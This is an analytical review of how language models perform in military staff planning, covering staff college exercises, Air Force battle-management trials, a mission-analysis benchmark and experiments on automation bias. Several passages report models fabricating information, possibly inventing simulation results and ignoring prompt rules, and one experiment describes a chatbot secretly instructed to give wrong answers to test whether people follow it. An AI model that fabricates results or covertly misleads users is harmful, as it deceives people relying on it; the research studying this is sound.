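### Coherent plans without priorities in Japan

A staff could catch every error on the Fort Polk list and still have a bad plan. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (2026), Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, describes plans that are accurate and well organised but don't help in making the main decision. He draws on sustained use of language models in real campaign planning, which sets out what a headquarters will try to achieve over a long period. His team mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on classified networks,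 through the Maven Smart System, and also tried other companies' models through the Ask Sage service.

U.S. Forces Japan keeps forces ready, manages an alliance, carries out policy and conducts diplomacy, often at the same time. These jobs compete for people, money and the commander's attention. When the planners asked models to organise the command's work, the models produced plans with evenly weighted objectives and neat lines of effort, but the plans did not specify which objective should take priority when two needed the same resources.

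Suppose a plan has three objectives: strengthening air bases, training with Japanese units and preparing to evacuate civilians. It correctly says that each is important and needs five engineer teams, but the command has only ten teams. A reviewer who checks every sentence against its source will find nothing wrong, because the problem is that the plan doesn't decide which objectives will get fewer teams than they need. If the commander approves the plan as written, somebody else will make that decision later, perhaps a scheduler who gives the teams to whoever asks first.

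A reviewer would do better to ask what the plan gives up than to look for fabrication, because a plan that gives up nothing is probably unfinished. Checking the plan against sources will not help much with this problem.

Staffs wrote plans like this long before language models. Denzel argues that writing them used to be slow, and that the work forced planners to spend time on the difficult parts. Now a staff can have a plan that looks good enough to brief before anyone has argued about priorities. Denzel says he has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision while acknowledging that judgment cannot be automated. He does not say how many staffs did this or how often.

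His team found a use for the same weakness. Since a new draft took little effort, the planners had models produce several competing descriptions of the command's purpose, then looked for where each one failed. A description usually put one role above another. For example, one that presented the command as a fighting headquarters might treat diplomacy as a supporting task, while one built around the alliance might treat combat readiness that way. The planners used these differences in priority to identify choices that the commander needed to make.

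In the end, they advised the commander to accept that the command had three distinct roles, each with its own missions and priorities, rather than adopt any of the single descriptions. The commander agreed. That may have been the right decision, but it looks a little like the problem Denzel warns about. Two roles can still need the same engineer team on the same day, and priorities within each role do not settle which role gets it. The difference is that this commander knew about the conflict and chose to accept it.

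Denzel also claims that better prompts and better data cannot fix the problem, because priority comes from a commander's authority, not from the data. He is right that a model cannot decide which risk a commander should accept. But prompts can do a lot to show where a decision is missing. A planner can ask a model to list every resource that two objectives both need, or to rank the objectives and list what the lowest-ranked one would lose. Asking for several competing drafts is itself a way of prompting.

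The account is one planner's interpretation of work he took part in. It includes no drafts, so readers cannot judge how misleading they were. No team planned the same campaign without a model, and planners might have noticed the three roles anyway because they worked in them every day. The account is more useful for identifying a type of failure that a count of factual errors would miss.

### When student planners used a model and when they stopped

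The Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language model tool in four of the five planning exercises of its 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), written by a faculty member and a graduate, describes the results from student surveys and the vendor's usage data. Students used the tool most during mission analysis, when they gathered ideas and information, and less in the later steps. Those who kept using it reported better answers. They may have learned to write better prompts, or students who got poor answers may have stopped using it.

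Students also used the tool more when they worked outside their own speciality. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when his exercise role was logistics or information planner. In the last and largest exercise, many students had jobs that matched their training, and those who consulted the tool often found its answers redundant.

Asking a model about logistics makes some sense for an artillery officer, who has more to learn about logistics than about guns. But it also means that people rely on the model most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. An experienced logistician might notice at once that a fuel estimate assumes paved roads, while an artillery officer could copy it into the plan. The officer should at least show the answer to a logistician, if the staff has one with time to check it.

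*AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by the instructor Thad Weist, describes an exercise at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which 61 students acted as a division staff and a single medical service officer ran the imaginary corps headquarters above them. The officer was not an expert in targeting or reconnaissance planning, so AI generated the enemy updates, damage reports and guidance for the students. Weist considers the guidance "high-quality", though the officer producing it was poorly placed to judge. The exercise's summaries averaged 20 pages with AI, whereas in earlier years they were rarely longer than three.

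Inventing things was acceptable there because a made-up enemy rocket launcher gave the students something to respond to, but such inventions would be dangerous in a real headquarters. A 20-page summary would also take much longer to check than a three-page one. Weist himself warns of "voluminous but shallow products" and of staff accepting them uncritically under time pressure.

Chapa and Cantu offer other reasons why the Marine students stopped using the tool. Many had little experience with language models, struggled to get anything useful and became frustrated. They were also working in a small group, where it was often easier to ask the person across the table, who knew the plan and could argue back. The surveys do not separate these causes and the article gives no usage numbers, so we cannot tell whether students stopped using the tool because its answers were bad, because they did not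 need them or because the group had moved on to talking.

The Fort Polk staff used AI heavily in the late stages of planning, whereas the Marine students lost interest in it at that point. Preparation probably explains the difference. Bell's sections had loaded their own formats and procedures into their bots, and the captains used the tools to write up plans that already existed, while most of the students were using an unfamiliar tool.

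Chapa and Cantu recommend prompt templates, training and fixed points at which a team must use AI. Training seems clearly worthwhile. Compulsory use is riskier, because some of the students who ignored the tool were experts who had found it redundant, and they would have to read and check answers they did not need. A team could instead let experts write their own analysis first, then require them to compare it with the AI's at one or two points where outside ideas are most valuable.

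Ordinary software problems also affect how people use these tools. Silas Schaeffer, a contractor for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained in DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete* that GenAI.mil could analyse a PDF of survey results but could not produce a downloadable spreadsheet, so users had to copy the text and build one by hand. The platform also did not retain earlier conversations, so each new one started without the user's preferences or background information. Both problems are annoying and can lead to errors. Someone copying survey answers may skip a row, and someone explaining an operation to the tool again may forget to mention that a bridge is closed. Features like these change quickly, so these complaints may already be out of date.

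### What General Taylor said about his chatbot

The most famous account of a senior officer using a chatbot is also the least informative. In October 2025 Maj. Gen. William "Hank" Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "chat and I" had become "really close lately". Wilkins's *Top US Army General Says He's Letting ChatGPT Make Military Decisions* turned the remark into a story about a general handing over command decisions.

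In U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), a reporter asked Taylor what questions he put to generative AI. He answered that he had been working on leadership and "individual decision-making", and was "trying to build models to help all of us". By "models" he may well have meant ways of thinking about a decision. He did not name ChatGPT or describe any military decision that a chatbot had influenced. DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* stayed close to his words and took "Chat" as slang for chatbots in general.

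The remark changed again as other people repeated it. Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026) says that Taylor encouraged his subordinates to use the chatbot for personal decisions, which goes further than his wish to "help all of us".

An Eighth Army spokesman later told a reporter that Taylor used AI tools in a "learning and exploratory capacity" and did not use them for personnel, operational or command decisions, according to The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*. The spokesman said Taylor had tried both publicly available and Army-approved tools. This fits most of the transcript, but Taylor had also described asking AI about personal decisions that affect "not only me but my organization" and its readiness. A commander's habits of thought can influence his orders even if he never asks a chatbot about them.

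His remarks are therefore fair evidence that a senior commander consulted a chatbot about how to make decisions, but they provide no evidence that it gave him bad advice. Taylor also mentioned AI as a help in writing weekly reports, which is much closer to ordinary staff work. However, the reporter's next question was about Taylor's own use of generative AI, and the weekly reports got far less attention than the chatbot.

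## Trials and wargames with AI-assisted staffs

The brigade at Fort Polk and the planners in Japan had no staff working without AI to compare themselves with, but several trials at American staff colleges and in the US Air Force included one. Most of the organisers found that AI made planning much faster. It is less clear whether the plans were better, because the organisers usually measured planning time more carefully than the quality of the plans.

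### Fourteen students against two

The trial closest to ordinary staff work took place at the Command and General Staff College. Thad Weist, an instructor, and Maj. Skyler Kepley, a student, described it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did a mission analysis the usual way, working from the order, its annexes and the commander's guidance, with very little AI. Two other students built AI agents on Palantir Vantage, a data platform, and used them to produce a briefing from the same scenario.

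The two students finished in two hours, spending one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products. The team of fourteen took about five hours, or five and a half if the listed times for analysis, slides and rehearsal are added up. That is about 70 person-hours against 4. But Weist and Kepley list no time for the smaller team to rehearse or to check the agents' work against the order. The slower method also produced fourteen officers who knew the problem well, which a staff needs when it moves on to courses of action.

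The first of four agents read the whole scenario, the Army's manuals and the commander's guidance, then listed tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions and risks for each staff section. The second analysed the enemy and the terrain, using only the base order, the intelligence annex and the relevant manuals. The third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. The fourth turned all of this into slides. It had no access to the original documents, so it could not have restored a condition from the order that an earlier agent had dropped.

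The students used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the agents' instructions, but the agents themselves ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. The results therefore show what older models could do. A staff repeating the trial today would probably get better text and might get usable maps.

The agents' briefing scored 60 per cent "equivalence" to the human one, or 90 per cent when the scorers left out slides that depended heavily on visuals. The intelligence section scored 30 per cent. The intelligence agent could describe the terrain and the enemy's likely positions in words but could not draw them, and a commander deciding where to cross a river needs a map more than a written description. If every slide counted equally and the visual slides also scored about 30 per cent, they made up half the briefing, and the 90 per cent score covers only the other half.

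Some parts of the briefing were missing, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame gaps in the instructions, but identifying risks was one of the first agent's jobs, so the risks may also have been lost between that agent's output and the slides. A reviewer with a checklist would notice a missing risk section, but a single risk missing from that section is much harder to notice.

The trial was also meant to test whether agents could fill gaps in a staff's expertise. Weist and Kepley conclude that the intelligence agent did, because its text closely matched the human analysis. Although this result is encouraging, they do not describe how a team without an intelligence officer would have checked the text. The two students could see that the maps were missing, but they might not have noticed if the agent had misjudged the enemy's reserve.

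### What the match scores can measure

On the trial's scale, 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human briefing. That briefing therefore served as the correct answer, although students wrote it in an afternoon and nobody reports having checked it for mistakes.

Suppose the briefing contains 100 points, the human staff got 80 right, and the agents matched the staff on 90. If those matches include all 20 of the staff's mistakes, the agents got only 70 points right. If the agents instead matched all 80 correct points, made 10 of the same mistakes and got the other 10 points right, they got 90 right. The score therefore doesn't show whether the agents were more or less accurate than the staff.

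Both teams worked from the same documents, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If both copy a wrong figure from the order or miss the same implied task, the score does not change.

The scale also works badly when the agents do better than the students. Weist and Kepley thought the agents' problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students', but their scale, applied strictly, would deduct points for each improvement. The scorers may have given credit anyway, in which case a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean a 90 per cent match with the students' work.

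### Newer models and an expert answer key

A better method is to have experts list what a good analysis must contain before anyone sees the answers. In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues used this method in *MA-Bench* to test 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells the military planning system Donovan. Military planners wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents like those a joint staff receives. They also wrote a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements. Each model had to read the documents and write a mission analysis of at most 3,000 words.

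The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 per cent of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, the pass rate was 58 per cent for points stated in a single document, 49 per cent for points that had to be assembled from several, and 33 per cent for judgments that no document stated. The models passed 72 per cent of the items on limits that higher headquarters had imposed. They did worst at working out what information the commander would need before making a decision, at 31 per cent.

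One scenario concerns an American operation to protect civilians in Cuba. The commander must also prepare plans for regime change, which the president has not approved, and keep them clearly separate from the protective mission. If the staff merges the two, it could give Cuba and its allies evidence that the whole operation is an invasion. The scenario also includes a table of seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 wrote a brief that cited the table three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate but too vague for the officer who has to request the use of an airfield and needs to know which governments to call.

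About 60 per cent of the failures to meet a requirement were omissions, and fewer than 2 per cent were incorrect or unsupported statements. These shares are approximate because they come from a keyword search of the grader's explanations, which left 28 per cent of the failures unclassified. The planners had also listed mistakes that a brief should avoid, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. On average, each brief contained between three and five of these mistakes, about two of them critical.

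These results are consistent with the staff college's much higher score. Weaker models scored 90 per cent on the non-visual slides when compared with students' work, while stronger models scored at most 62 per cent against an expert list. The tasks differed, but part of the gap could be because the students left out many of the same things as the agents.

The test has no human baseline, because planners graded the models' briefs but wrote none of their own. An experienced staff might score 90 per cent or 55. The planners also disagreed about what counted as a pass. When four of them graded the same 190 items, their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and they split evenly on 26 items. A language model did the rest of the grading. It agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with each other, and graders from two other companies ranked the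 models in nearly the same order.

The word limit lowered some models' scores. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 0.078 on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Raising the models' reasoning effort changed scores by at most 0.08, and sometimes lowered them. The models also wrote their briefs alone, from one prompt, whereas a planner working with a model could have asked "which governments?" and got the seven names in seconds. The test is therefore good evidence about first drafts, but weaker evidence about what a competent officer can get from a model in an hour.

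A content filter also cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence, including all of the model's briefs for one of the ten scenarios. On the rest, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5. A headquarters that depended on such a tool could lose it in a crisis whose subject matter triggered the filter, and would need people who could do the analysis without it.

### More turns in a staff college wargame

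War-gaming the courses of action gives a staff another chance to find what the mission analysis missed. On 12 November 2025, the Command and General Staff College had 32 officers war-game with an agent on Vantage, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). Two members of the college's staff wrote the account with four student officers, at least three of whom were in the groups that played. The six writers do not name the model.

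The scenario was a war against a major power in the Indo-Pacific. Each turn, the officers entered their units' locations and tasks in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, supplies, enemy moves and new intelligence. The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams working without AI completed one or two. Nine appears to be the combined total, so each group averaged four or five turns, which is still a large gain.

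The paper also makes the much bigger claim that the agent's nine turns were worth 900 ordinary ones, because it ran hundreds of random simulations within each turn. The paper mentions no separate program for running these simulations, and a language model can write a convincing table of simulation results without having simulated anything. Even real simulations would only repeat the same assumptions about missiles and ships hundreds of times, whereas officers playing another turn might question those assumptions.

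On the sixth turn, the agent identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base, which the supply officers had missed. This is the best example in any of these trials of a model finding something that mattered. Tracking fuel across many units for several turns is dull work that tired people do badly.

The officers also caught mistakes. They raised the enemy's lethality because the agent underestimated how many missiles the enemy would fire at once. They corrected optimistic loss estimates using probability tables that the instructors had prepared, stopped the agent from moving supply units without orders, and reminded it of the situation when the conversation grew too long for it to retain. Earlier versions of the exercise had favoured the American side, which the authors call "unacceptable Blue bias". Playing more turns does not average out such a bias, because if the agent underestimates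 enemy missiles every time, the result of every turn will be too optimistic.

The officers validated each turn in a discussion lasting 60 to 90 seconds. Reading 1,000 words at 250 words a minute takes four minutes. The officers may have read the output beforehand, since each turn lasted 15 to 25 minutes, or divided it among themselves. But the discussion was too short to trace many figures back to their sources. The authors report the errors the officers corrected but, like the captains at Fort Polk, have no count of errors that went unnoticed.

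They also report that the groups with AI identified 40 per cent more risks and alternative developments than the others. Groups that play more turns have more opportunities to find risks, and an agent can easily lengthen a list. The article does not report how many of the extra risks were serious, which a commander would want to know. Senior observers thought the final plans were comparable to those of an experienced theatre headquarters. That is a strong endorsement if the observers did not know which teams had used AI, but the article does not describe a blind comparison.

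### "The machine said it was okay"

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a worse experience for a team at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. Officers on a course for theatre army staffs were playing a game set in the Pacific, and one team had Donovan, running GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier games. When they allowed it, the players immediately asked it for a solution.

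Donovan recommended a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on available resources. The players adopted it and realised about 30 minutes later that it could not work. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the delay nearly made the team lose the game, and they see both anchoring and automation bias in what happened.

The sequence looks like anchoring, and the quotation is good evidence that one officer deferred to the tool after the team had found the fault. But teams without AI also become attached to bad plans, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not report how long another team took to abandon one. They fairly describe their evidence as "anecdotal and experiential". Estimating how often people defer to a machine in this way would require controlled experiments.

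An exercise at the college on 1 July 2025 gave partly contrary evidence. Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, again using Donovan. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they were able to depart from it.

However, neither the students nor Donovan raised Taiwan. The lead facilitator said that students had stopped addressing it once it dropped out of the news. An American response to China could affect Taiwan even when the attack has nothing to do with the island, so a good adviser might have asked about it. Because the model and the students both missed the issue, comparing their papers would not have revealed the omission.

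One exercise cannot support Wilcox and Metcalf's general conclusions that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent and that no amount of prompting will produce insights beyond a model's limits. Tension over Taiwan has ample precedent, and the model's training text will have included a great deal about it. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so a simpler explanation for the model's failure to raise it is that the model kept to the subject it was given. A student could have asked, "Which countries does our proposal affect that we have not mentioned?" That question takes little effort to try and might have worked even on GPT-4o.

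GPT-4o was over a year old at the time of these games, and OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models. The evidence about how people use the models goes out of date more slowly. Better models produce fewer plans that ignore resources, but an officer who sees a good plan every day for a month may be less likely to check a bad one.

### Distances, maps and repeated questions

The War College had found more basic problems with Donovan in a week-long wargame at the secret level in late May 2025. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan could not calculate. When a planner asked how long a unit would take to reach a town, it produced a plausible number instead of dividing the distance by the speed. It also reasoned poorly about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable,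 and it did not remember earlier work unless users managed its memory.

Scale AI could have fixed at least the first problem by connecting the model to a calculator. But the defence programme that paid for the Donovan licences could not pay for further development, so the system did not improve. Wilcox and Pfaff describe vendors who struggle to get useful feedback from operational units, and units that keep experimenting with tools they know are inadequate. Under such conditions, a fault in any product that a developer could fix in a week can remain in a headquarters' system until the contract ends.

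Researchers at Dakota State University had similar trouble at a lower level of command. In 2024 the US government had invited companies to propose ways to automate course of action development for battalions. Schroder and colleagues built a prototype on Palantir's AIP platform, fine-tuned a model on military manuals, and tested the system on tactical scenarios drafted by senior military professionals. It produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its graphics were weak, its outputs were inconsistent, it misinterpreted data, and it was difficult to connect to other systems.

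Inconsistent answers undermine a staff's comparison of courses of action. Suppose an officer asks a model for a plan on Monday and gets an attack from the north, then enters the same facts on Tuesday and gets one from the south. The officer might think that something in the situation favours the south, when the difference came only from the model's random choice of words. Asking the question several times would expose the inconsistency, and the different answers might suggest useful options.

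The Dakota State study appeared in December 2025, and the Donovan games are older, so neither shows what current models cannot do. More recent evidence is limited. The Fort Polk brigade, using its own tools, still found wrong movement times in April 2026. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked only for written briefs, so their test does not show whether newer models can draw an accurate map of the enemy's positions.

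### The Air Force's 400-fold speed-up

The most striking speed figures come from the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. A battle management crew has minutes to choose a response, and a simulation or a panel can often judge whether it would work, while a staff has hours or days and writes documents for many readers. The trials are useful here mainly because they also compare people with machines at producing courses of action.

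In DASH-2 in 2025, people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) put the difference in speed at 400-fold. But Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the programme, said that not all of the AI plans were workable. The errors in them were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

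Checking for subtle errors can use up much of the time saved. If an experienced officer needs two minutes to check each of the ten plans, that takes 20 minutes, longer than the crew took to write three of its own. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem, according to Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Nobody could check that many, so a crew would have to rely on the software's ranking and check only the top few. The quality of the ranking would then matter more than the number of solutions.

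The official account is also more favourable than the general's. Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing involved, reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance". The two statements are compatible if the people also made many unworkable plans. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to over 90 per cent. This is encouraging because it suggests that some errors have a single cause that a developer can remove, but it also means that one fault spoiled at least a fifth of that tool's recommendations.

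DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, presents it as a major step for AI in military decisions. The best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid" 97 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people, who took about 19 minutes.

The Air Force took the first figure from the best of several tools, while the second describes the human participants generally, so the comparison favours the machines. If seven equally good tools each produced a workable plan 80 per cent of the time, and judges looked at 30 plans from each, the best of the seven would usually score close to 90 per cent by luck. Luck of this kind is very unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 48 to 97, but the published figures don't show how the other tools did, and some could have been worse than the crews.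 An air force choosing software has good reason to look at the best tool, but it should test that tool again on new problems, because the tool's first score is probably a little too high.

The human participants also worked at a disadvantage. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the trial, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training. They knew mostly about air operations but had an hour to solve problems such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had to remember about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot parts of it when they needed them.

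The software had the same 20 pages and could use all of them throughout. Its developers had also helped it a great deal. The company with the 97 per cent score had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form the tool could process. This took hours of human work, which the 19-minute comparison leaves out. During an operation, a headquarters could not count on having time for such work, though it could prepare some data, such as missile ranges, in advance.

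Ohlund said that his team observed no hallucinations, but this is limited evidence about language models. Henley mentions such models as a particular source of the risk of hallucination but does not identify which tools used them. Some may have relied on conventional software that searches through combinations of aircraft and weapons. Such software cannot invent a missile that is missing from its list, so the absence of hallucinations would be no reason to trust a chatbot. The simulation also left out most of the weather, which the organisers added by hand through events such as airfield closures. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that developers have fixed errors like the wrong sensor in DASH-2.

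One participant, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. These modest conclusions fit the evidence better than the headline figures do.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool built by different companies. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the available means, and the third added the supporting forces and timing. Capt. Adam Sochia said that his team could now complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Practice probably helped too, and the developers were changing the tools in response to the crews' comments. Henley, in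 *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reports a remarkable rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week but does not say what share of them were workable. If each of the three tools were right 90 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73 per cent of the time.

The Air Force also gave no accuracy figures for its next trial, in July 2026. Ohlund said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that future experiments would present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be closer to staff work, but answers to them would be much harder to score as viable or not.

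### Comparisons with a control group

A small experiment by the simulation company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had the best design of any of these trials, although the task was very different from headquarters work. Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. Ten people had to protect a simulated industrial site from intruders, attacks and accidents, and could send a drone, a patrol boat, a guard and other units. Each person did the task with and without an AI assistant, at a quiet tempo with five threats and a busy one with fourteen. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

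The assistant used three OpenAI models from 2024. The o1 model wrote an overall plan at the start, o1-mini suggested the next step as events unfolded, and GPT-4o answered questions. The suggestions were credible, but people using the assistant did not resolve threats better or respond faster. They used it relatively little, and it distracted them, especially when they were busy. It also fabricated information and failed to follow rules in its prompt.

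With only ten participants, the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit but missed a moderate one. All ten were CAE employees without military experience, and the task left little time for reading. A planning staff with a whole afternoon would surely get more out of an assistant. Still, good suggestions did not automatically lead to better results, which the organisers would not have learned if they had graded only the suggestions.

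Commercial claims are harder to assess. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* refers to Thunderforge, a planning project at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe, but does not explain what the company compared to get the 36% figure or whether the time includes checking the output. Scale AI's policy paper *Agentic Warfare* acknowledges that promising pilots have produced "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and purchasing. It recommends that every major wargame using AI compare staffs with and without it and record the results. The recommendation is good, although Scale AI would benefit from more wargames with AI.

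Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released their scenarios and requirements, which provide much of the material for such a trial. Organisers could give the same documents to several staffs, let half of them use a model, and have planners grade the briefs without knowing which staffs had used one. The organisers could also record the hours each staff spends on checking as well as drafting. The main obstacle is staff time, because a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief.

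## Experiments on over-reliance

The Army War College team that clung to an unworkable plan from its AI tool is a single case, so it cannot show how often people defer to a machine. Experimenters can measure this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. The military experiments mostly use simple visual tasks, and the experiments with language models come from laboratories and medicine, so any estimate of over-reliance in staff papers has to draw on both.

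### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with ten or seven seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

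In most rounds, participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice would be right. Participants could then keep their first answer or change it.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but too little to recognise its limits. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm. The chance peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16 per cent at the top of the scale.

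This pattern is plausible, but it describes how often people changed their answers, not how often they made mistakes. Someone who changes a wrong answer to a right one has used the tool well, so the drop from 25 to 16 per cent could partly reflect knowledgeable people ignoring good advice. Few participants were near the top of the scale, which runs from 0 to 1. About three-quarters scored below 0.31, and only 25 answered both questions about AI fully correctly.

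Most participants were also bad at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would have averaged 2.5. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested adviser, even if the advice is wrong. These participants had no way to check the algorithm's accuracy, so it is hard to call their reliance excessive.

### West Point cadets and civilians

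*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 study of future Army officers based on the same experiment. It compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from the earlier survey, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft's wings and tail with a guide.

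The cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. The paper also gives adjusted probabilities of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent for the same error. These are higher mainly because they cover only the rounds with wrong advice, whereas the first pair counts errors as a share of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The adjusted probabilities also account for differences between the groups, such as age, sex and performance in practice.

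The table assumes that half the advice was wrong, since the researchers chose at random.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the wrong answer on AI advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of rounds with wrong advice, if these were half | about 7.8% | about 18.0% |
| Adjusted probability in the paper | 8.3% | 18.2% |

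The higher pair of figures better measures how often people follow a machine when it is wrong. The cadets' figure is uncertain because it depends on very few errors, and its 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. The civilians' interval is 15.0 to 21.3 per cent, so the gap between the groups is probably real.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and civilians did so in 45.1 per cent. These figures are much harder to interpret. The denominator is again all the easy rounds. If half the advice was right, the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of about 258 rounds with correct advice, or 89 per cent. In many of those rounds, they must have been right already and had nothing to change.

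The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If their first answers were as accurate in the later rounds, about 199 of the 258 needed no change, and cadets rejected correct advice in about half of the other 59 rounds. Civilians got only 52 per cent right in practice, and the same calculation suggests that they rejected correct advice about 80 per cent of the time when they needed it. The practice rounds had no time limit, so the true rates could be quite different. But the paper's nearly equal percentages do not establish that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

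The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate, but it didn't help the cadets in this experiment because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

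### From aircraft to staff papers

A cadet could check an aircraft's identity in a few seconds by comparing three features with a guide, but an officer checking a model's mission analysis may need an uninterrupted hour to find out whether it includes every task in a division's order. The cadets' low error rate is therefore encouraging for output that staff can check quickly and reliably, such as a unit's name that they can compare with the task organisation, but less encouraging for a long summary.

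The experiment also measured only errors in which participants acted on wrong advice. It never required them to notice that the adviser had failed to warn them about something. A headquarters could test for that by giving an officer a list of the contradictions in an order, with one left out, and seeing whether the officer found it.

The participants also had to answer before they saw the advice, which probably made them look more careful than staff would be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, lists this among the methods that reduced over-reliance in earlier research. A planner who asks a model for a draft usually has no answer of their own to compare it with.

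Timing also weakens the comparison between the groups. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task had not changed and that the average person still knew little about AI. That is reasonable, but young people who had seen chatbots make mistakes for two years could have become more sceptical without any military training. Repeating the survey with civilians would test this explanation.

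The cadets were also volunteers, 45 per cent of those the course director emailed, and their average age was under 23. An experienced logistics officer would know more about fuel than a cadet, but would have more papers to read and more reason to trust a tool that had worked all year. An experiment with individuals at screens cannot measure how much a captain might hesitate to question a draft that the chief of staff had already praised.

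### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

People deferred far more often in an experiment with a chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, January 2026) reported three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. The experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

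In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and another 238 could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o. The researchers gave the chatbot hidden instructions to provide the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time.

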